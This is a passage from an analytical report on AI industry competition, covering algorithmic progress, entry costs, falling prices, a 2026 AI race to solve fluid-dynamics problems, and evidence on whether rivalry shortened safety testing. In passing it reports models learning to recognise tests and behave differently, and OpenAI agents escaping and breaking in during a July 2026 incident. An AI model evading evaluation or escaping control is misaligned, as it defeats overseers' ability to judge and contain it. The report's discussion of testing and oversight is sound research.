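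In experiments with transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

At 2023 levels of compute, their extrapolation gives a total gain of 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
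| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| DeepMind's correction to the scaling laws | 3.7 |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 |

The first two factors depend on scale. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divided up the logarithm of the total gain, and these two factors account for 88% of it. A developer with a very small budget might have gained only 20-fold from all the improvements, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade.

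If this is right, a large developer benefits much more from a discovery than a small one does. It may also be the only one that can recognise the discovery, since a method that looks ordinary in a small test might be excellent in a large one. That weakens the case for many small frontier developers, because five companies with a fifth of the compute each may all miss something that one company with all of it would notice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has been biased towards large scale, and considers an extreme version in which better algorithms bring no further progress until developers have enough compute to use them.

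The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. They did not test better training data, and their study ends before reasoning models appeared. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, so there may be many small discoveries they did not count. And a method that helps most at large scale does not have to come from a large developer. The transformer, for example, was already clearly better than its competitors after a few days of training on eight chips.

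### The cost of entry

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A newcomer with a budget equal to Anthropic's for all of 2023 could match Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 rate of spending for about four days.

These totals include the cost of serving customers, and developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run. As a rough estimate, renting 200,000 H100 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $860 million. OpenAI had the equivalent of more than eight times that many chips at the end of 2025. Preliminary experiments and failed runs add to the cost, and an inexperienced newcomer should expect some failures.

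Google, Meta and Amazon can fund AI development from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on revenue from customers. It is difficult for a newcomer to win customers before it has a competitive model. A senior Google engineer argued in a memo leaked in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had much protection from newcomers. Vipra and Korinek replied that the barriers to entry were substantial for the most advanced models, and cited scarce talent and data as well as compute.

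DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI all started in 2023 and became serious competitors. A hedge fund backed DeepSeek and Elon Musk backed xAI, so neither was a typical start-up. Doing the same today would take far more money.

### Why falling prices do not settle the matter

Users have benefited from progress as AI has become cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

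Both of those models came from OpenAI, so competition may not explain the lower price. A single developer can cut its costs by finding better methods or buying better chips, and even a monopolist usually passes on some of the saving. In the earlier example based on Arrow's paper, the monopolist cut its price by 10 when its costs fell by 20.

Prices can also fall without technical progress if rivals force a developer to accept a smaller profit. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out that such declines end once prices approach costs. Developers may charge less than their costs for a time, using investors' money to win customers.

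One way to separate these effects is to look at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can run these models for customers, so nobody should be able to charge much more than the running cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses this approach and also removes the effect of cheaper hardware. It estimates that prices for a given performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms alone would have cut them about 3-fold. If the total is 10-fold, hardware and market changes together account for the remaining factor of about 3.3.

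Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first developer to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology remove it. That is plausible, but the first model to reach a new level is also often large and not yet made efficient by its developer, and a monopolist's prices might fall in a similar way.

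Competition may have caused more of the fall in prices than the part that comes from lower profits, because developers may look harder for better algorithms when they have rivals. We cannot tell from price data how hard they would have looked without rivals.

### Two attempts on the same equations

A 2026 contest in mathematics shows in unusual detail what a second effort adds. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. The Euler equations describe fluids without friction and are somewhat easier to work with. For both sets of equations, showing that a singularity can form without an outside force is a stronger result than showing that it can form with one.

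| | With an outside force | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Euler** | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September | OpenAI, 8 September; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 20 November |
| **Navier–Stokes** | OpenAI, 8 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November |

Levent Alpöge works at Anthropic, but he collaborated privately with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. By 22 August they had a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs.

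According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rival effort began on 1 September, after staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. About 100 AI agents settled the unforced Euler question in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 found a proof 88 hours after the effort began. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

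Rivalry clearly hurried OpenAI, but OpenAI managed much of the search in the way Arrow recommended for a single organisation. It gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches, then shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. Separate companies would not normally coordinate this way, so the episode is stronger evidence for the value of parallel attempts than for the value of separate companies.

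According to Quanta Magazine, both September efforts relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity. Their method needed an irregular outside force, and both teams found ways to make the force smooth. How independent the two efforts were is disputed. Buckmaster has raised the possibility that OpenAI benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with its models. OpenAI denies having seen that work but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

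Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the different route that Buckmaster and Alpöge took to the Navier–Stokes result in November. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact one exists close to it. Their proof does not need the outside force that OpenAI's proof depended on. The November Euler proof reached a conclusion that OpenAI had already published, but it was written for people to read.

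In September, Buckmaster and Alpöge had little time to write readable proofs. They published earlier than they wanted because news of their progress had reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, calling it "AI slop". Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to such contests in a declaration posted by Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but complained that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings. Hurried announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or to credit the people whose work made them possible.

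NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) also reported that mathematicians were learning little from OpenAI's solution. In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed with the medallists. He argued that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, and that some human proofs are also too long for any one person to absorb. He did not think it was necessarily a fault that an AI proof may take many mathematicians to interpret.

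The medallists' objection applies beyond mathematics. In Loury's patent race, whoever makes the discovery first wins the prize, even if no one else understands the discovery. If explanation is part of a discovery's value, a race rewards the wrong thing. The second Euler proof partly answers this objection, because one of the competitors went back and did some of the slower work.

### Without a comparison

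Nobody can test what a sole AI developer would have discovered since 2017. The delays in the table of advances measure how quickly rivals adopted an idea, not how long its inventor would have taken to develop it alone. If Google would have built something like ChatGPT a year later, then OpenAI's existence brought that advance forward by a year, but the gap might also have been six months or two years.

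The effects of scale and competition are also hard to separate because the two grew together. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the measured gain to methods that need a lot of compute, but developers might have bought far less compute if they had not been competing. A single developer could have pooled everyone's chips, but it might not have felt it needed so many.

The record is more useful for judging particular claims. It seems unlikely that one organisation would have tried everything, since OpenAI committed to scale before Google did and DeepSeek economised in ways that richer companies had less reason to. But none of the four advances seems to have required ten frontier developers. Two or three large developers that differed from one another, together with universities and smaller companies free to publish, could plausibly have produced most of the progress.

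## Whether rival developers have cut safety testing

Race models predict that developers under competitive pressure will test their AI systems less. There is some, though uneven, evidence that this has happened. Under developers' own policies, some of their safety promises now depend on what rivals do. Reports of shorter testing come mostly from testers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the claim that competition is the cause is largely inference.

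### From months to days

Outside testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, but some had less than a week to examine o3 before its release in April 2025. The Financial Times reported both figures, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised its report as a fall from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the information came from eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside.

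The sources said that testers had found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. A one-week test would probably have missed them, although people who had already tested GPT-4 might know better where to look. Testers were also concerned that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one it released to the public, and sometimes relied on an earlier model's results. Tests of an earlier version or model can miss whatever the last stage of training added, however long they take.

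Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness. He did not dispute the shorter testing times in the reply TechBriefly quotes.

OpenAI wrote in its safety report on GPT-4 that it had finished training the model in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, wrote that it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time. It expected that more work would have brought out better performance from the model. Testing time at OpenAI has therefore probably fallen, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

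Some summary websites give the cut as a percentage without a source, and these figures are not reliable evidence. A 96% cut, calculated from six months for GPT-4 and one week for o3, would be misleading because the six months is how long testers had access to GPT-4, not how much work they did, and the week applies only to some of o3's testers.

A case at Anthropic shows that the number of days spent on testing can be misleading. In February 2025, shortly before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the team offered to finish the extra tests in 72 hours by working through the night. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way. The team took almost a week and concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late,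 and Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

Those extra tests took about a week, roughly as long as some testers had to evaluate o3. A week may be enough to answer one question about one danger, but it is very little time for a full assessment. Much of this account also comes from Amodei, and it makes him look good.

More recent evidence is again anonymous. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days to study a model when they had previously had weeks. The available figures measure different things, so they do not form a proper series:

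| Model | Release | What is known about testing time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Seven months from the end of training to release | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months for outside testers | Unnamed testers and staff |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Almost a week of extra tests for one danger | Bloomberg Businessweek, which interviewed Amodei |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Unnamed testers and staff |
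| Unnamed frontier models | Around mid-2026 | Days for some testers, instead of weeks | Unnamed testers |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | At least two weeks from a public warning about its hacking ability to release | OpenAI |

### Models that came out before their safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model.

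A late report does not prove that a developer skipped tests. Google called its first release experimental and said it had already tested the model, but outsiders could not check those tests while people were using the model.

Large developers now face a legal risk if they publish reports late, because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice. We can't tell from the law or the document how long any developer tests its models.

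### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Developers' written safety promises are much better documented than the time they spend on testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. A model reaches the "High" level if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

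In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

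There is a reasonable argument for weakening safeguards in response to a rival when the danger is misuse. Suppose 100 people want AI's help with an attack and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, those 95 can use that model, and OpenAI's safeguards prevent very little. The argument fails for accidents. If OpenAI's own agents might escape from a test, a rival's carelessness doesn't make that less likely, so OpenAI's precautions are as useful as before. The condition about overall risk should rule out weaker safeguards in such cases, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

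If several developers had clauses like this, the least careful one could determine everyone's standards. Suppose three developers' safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 50% of attempted misuse. The first two could each drop to just above 50% and still be more protective than the third. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is careless. If each independently has a 10% chance of being careless, that likelihood is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

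Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision made it voluntary, rather than mandatory, for OpenAI to test whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the risk through its rules for users and other measures. The change reduced required testing, but OpenAI's explanation does not connect it with rivals.

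In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was revising the framework again because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI was still using the existing levels to classify its models.

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026, it went further than OpenAI by replacing this promise with a list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

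Anthropic's reasoning, which it kept in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July), resembles that of the race models. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It weakened its promise in response to competition it expected, which is not evidence that it had weakened any actual safeguard.

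An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained |
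| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise makes sense in theory. In the earlier example of two developers choosing between testing and early release, both would test if each could make a binding commitment to test whenever the other did. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which is harder to get for ten companies than for two.

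None of the three promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when race models predict the most danger. Anthropic wrote that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but its managers would be making that decision when they had the most to lose by pausing.

The revised policy places fewer limits on what Anthropic may build but requires more disclosure. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports, and outside experts review some of them. It also promised not to weaken its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever other companies do.

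### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, grades companies' safety practices twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, news reports and test results available by 3 June, plus companies' answers to a survey. Each expert graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

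These are some of the grades from the institute's summary:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
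| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Four of the eight companies graded both times got a lower overall grade the second time, and only Meta improved. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release systems even when that is "demonstrably unsafe". His claim goes further than the published policies, since OpenAI still promises not to release High-level models without adequate safeguards.

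OpenAI narrowly came first in the risk assessment column, the one most relevant to testing, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. It ranked above its rivals even though it reportedly gave testers days instead of months. The high ranking and the shorter testing time are compatible if OpenAI now runs more kinds of tests in less time.

The ranking is consistent with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which weak teams take the most risk when each team knows only its own capability. The three companies at the top of the index are among the strongest developers. But they are also among the richest, so they may rank higher because they can afford more safety staff.

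The index is better evidence of what companies publish than of what they do, because a company that tests carefully but says little about it would get a poor grade. Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios also noted that several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, so a different panel might have graded less harshly. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. None of this affects the finding on weakened promises, which anyone can check for Anthropic by comparing its earlier and later policies.

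### Why outside testers are falling behind

Outside testers would have trouble keeping up even if developers gave them as much time as before. According to the July Axios report, testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage limit before finishing a large test, and some can't afford the computing power that larger tests need.

Good test material is expensive too. The company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began.

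Testing takes more work as models improve. METR measures the length of tasks, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that this length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026. Timing people on 100 one-hour tasks takes 100 hours of skilled work, while timing them on 100 tasks of 27 hours each takes 2,700 hours, or more than a year of one person's time. Even if the testing period stayed the same, it would therefore cover less of what a model can do.

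More testing time would only partly help in evaluating models that behave better when they notice a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to recognise tests, so evaluators can't be sure how the models would behave in ordinary use.

Chan thought that testing periods were short and access was limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about how independent the evaluators are and how good their science is.

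Longer testing just before release would still miss some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

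Anthropic promised this kind of access in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo, one of the four, had complained that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's four-month project so much that Apollo might be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users.

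This is one of the clearer examples of a race to the top, since one company's promise led its closest rival to make a similar one within weeks. It also shows the limits of such a race, because a company can get most of the credit as soon as it makes a promise, while outsiders may need months to find out how much access the company gives.

### Delayed and restricted releases

Developers sometimes delay or restrict releases. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, the second time to run more safety tests, and released it in August. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos instead of offering it to all its customers. Restricting a release reduces sales but can also save scarce computing power, so safety may not be the only motive.

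The strongest example is OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI disclosed on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs, although the system adds about 20% to the computing power they need. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards for release.

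OpenAI did this while Anthropic was almost level with it, so its promises evidently still had some effect after the period the *AI Safety Index* covered. But the Hugging Face incident had just embarrassed the company, and it might otherwise have been less cautious. The new monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If so, the gap in monitoring came from a misjudgement that a developer without rivals could also have made.

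OpenAI has since proposed stricter checks. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in late September that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Checks during training would cover dangers that pre-release tests miss.

These cases show that competition does not always stop developers from delaying for safety. They are poor evidence of how often it does, because companies publicise delays that make them look careful and seldom mention tests they skipped. The delays were also short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a few days late and Astra's training paused for about two weeks, whereas the common rule in Gan's model would extend the most dangerous period of AI development by more than four years.

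### Whether competition is the cause

The companies have blamed competition for their weaker promises. Firstpost quotes Anthropic attributing its new policy to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This evidence is fairly direct, but a company that wants more freedom has a reason to blame its rivals.

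The case that competition shortened safety tests is weaker. TechBriefly attributes the rushed testing before o3's release to OpenAI's wish to stay competitive, but several other things changed at about the same time.

One possible reason for shorter testing periods is automation. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires automated tests for every model it covers and reserves slower testing by human experts for cases that seem to need it. A program can do overnight what once took people weeks. The shorter period is simply more efficient unless the automated tests miss problems that experts would have found, in which case it is a real cut in safety testing.

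Developers also release models more often. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 24 weeks of testing, and now releases eight, each after three weeks. Each model gets one-eighth as much testing, but the yearly total is still 24 weeks. Three weeks could be enough if each model differs only slightly from the last. Testing less often can even be better. Anthropic (2026) explains that in 2024 it extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

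Politics may also have contributed. In January 2025, three months before the Financial Times report, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to report safety test results to the government. New laws in California and Europe have since added obligations, but testers were still complaining about short testing periods in July 2026. The laws may have had little effect on the length of testing because they mostly require disclosure, not a minimum testing time.

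Even a developer without rivals would want to save money and start earning. OpenAI's new monitoring would add about $200 million to the cost of a $1 billion training run. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep producing better models to justify their valuations. Investors would probably put some of the same pressure on a monopolist, although its customers could not switch to a rival while they waited for a better model.

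Detailed records of testing could help separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Competition | A developer tests for less time when a rival has just released a similar model or is about to |
| Automation | Testing takes fewer days but finds as large a share of the faults |
| More frequent releases | Developers test each model less, but do as much testing in a year |
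| Political change | Developers under the same government change their testing together, whether or not they have close rivals |
| Cost | Developers drop the most expensive tests first, and bring them back when they become cheaper |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and some may themselves result from competition. If OpenAI releases models more often because of its rivals, and tests each one less because it releases more often, then competition has still shortened the tests. A study that compared only developers with the same release schedule would miss this effect.

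The records would need to show when each version of a model was ready, when each tester got access, how many hours and how much computing power the tests used, and which faults were found only after release. If testers find 40 serious faults before a release and users find 10 more afterwards, the tests caught 80% of the known faults. If a developer halved its testing time and the share stayed at 80%, the cut would have done little visible harm, but a drop to 50% would make the cut hard to defend. This measure works only for faults that users notice, so it would be of little use for assessing rare catastrophes.

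A proposal from November 2026 would produce some of these records. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers register a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then wait a fixed period before using it internally for anything except safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. The wait is meant to guarantee time for tests, but the auditor would also have reliable dates for every developer, which researchers could compare with rivals' release dates. If a developer usually tested for 30 days but for only 18 when a rival had just released a similar model, and its tests and costs were otherwise the same, competition would be the most likely reason for the shorter testing.

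## What experiments and other industries show

Researchers lack detailed records of how AI developers test their models, so for now the effect of competition is easier to isolate in experiments and other industries. Experimenters can set the rules of a race themselves. In some industries, competition has increased for only some firms, so researchers can compare them with the rest.

### A race in the laboratory

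In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online completed an experiment in which pairs played rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned 2 points against an Unsafe rival and 2.4 against a Safe one, compared with 0.6 and 1 for choosing Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

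Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from it. The more often the player had chosen Unsafe, the more likely a setback was. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In the 90% group, the expected length of a race is nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe in a race of that length, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points. A tiny lead decides this race, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so even a cautious player is tempted to take one risk.

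Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The data did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had made before the experiment. They had expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they had expected people with a greater taste for risk, measured by their choices among gambles, to choose Unsafe more often.

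Of the earlier events in each race, the rival's last move best predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of doing so were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. The evidence that position also mattered is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being further ahead was instead estimated to raise those odds.

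None of these later analyses was planned in advance, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as evidence of cause and effect. Still, people plausibly copy a rival's risk-taking. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals would let a company respond in much the same way.

Every player in the experiment had exactly one rival, so the results don't show whether people would have taken fewer risks alone or more risks against five rivals. The players also knew the exact risk, had no customers or regulators, and could not harm anyone else. A real developer knows much less about the risk and would bear only part of any harm.

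### Scientists racing to publish

Scientists who work out the shapes of proteins race one another because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. They grow crystals of a protein, collect X-ray data and fit a three-dimensional model to the data. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when the scientists collected their data and how well each model fits. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to measure speed and quality for about 20,400 structures.

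Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared, so they estimated how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from. More promising structures should attract more rivals. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

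Adjusting for the size and complexity of proteins, which could make promising ones harder to work with, reduced the quality gap by only a tenth. A better check on whether difficulty explains the gap came from publicly funded groups tasked with mapping as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins became more promising, but much less steeply than other scientists' did. The difference between the two declines is 0.4 standard deviations, which is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the harm from competition.

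One result fits less well, because structures that had actually been in a race took about five months less than others but were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals exist, so the races visible in the data are a poor measure of the pressure scientists feel.

In a survey to test this, 309 structural biologists imagined that they had promising early results. Those told that a rival was almost certainly doing the same work said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned fewer checks, but scored only 3.4% lower on an index of six kinds of check. People may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect could be larger. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

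The penalty for losing these races is moderate. *Scooped!*, a companion study by Hill and Stein (2025), found that the losing team's paper gets 21% fewer citations and is less likely to appear in a top journal. If that is enough to make scientists hurry, AI developers may cut their testing even if they don't believe the winner will take everything.

Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap by producing new versions of the same structures, but improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again, at about $120,000 a time. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, with a wider range under other assumptions. The original structures were available sooner, but about 35% of those from competing scientists were too blurred to meet a common standard for designing drugs.

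### Garages that pass dirty cars

Competition can also lead inspectors to cheat for their customers. New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do it. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year, and the garage may also lose thousands of dollars of that driver's repair work.

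*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a garage raised its pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, after adjustment for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this means roughly one more car passed for every 100 that should have failed.

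Two comparisons make cheating a likely explanation. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police and university garages, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect was also larger for cars that were easier to cheat on. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but the computer then shows some of its self-checks as incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from 2000 or earlier and only one for newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

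New garages responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. Bennett and colleagues point out that about three-quarters of new garages closed within two years, and that the fixed price kept them from winning customers with introductory discounts. Leniency was another way to attract customers. A new AI company that needs customers quickly could behave similarly.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found much larger effects in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. In 13 areas it added a competitor, mostly because the number of cars had grown. The study compared the same vehicles and firms before and after, using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. The existing firm's smog-check pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so it rejected about half as many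 cars. Pass rates started to climb about six months before the new rival opened, perhaps because firms wanted a reputation for being lenient. Air monitors in these areas then recorded about 20% more pollution.

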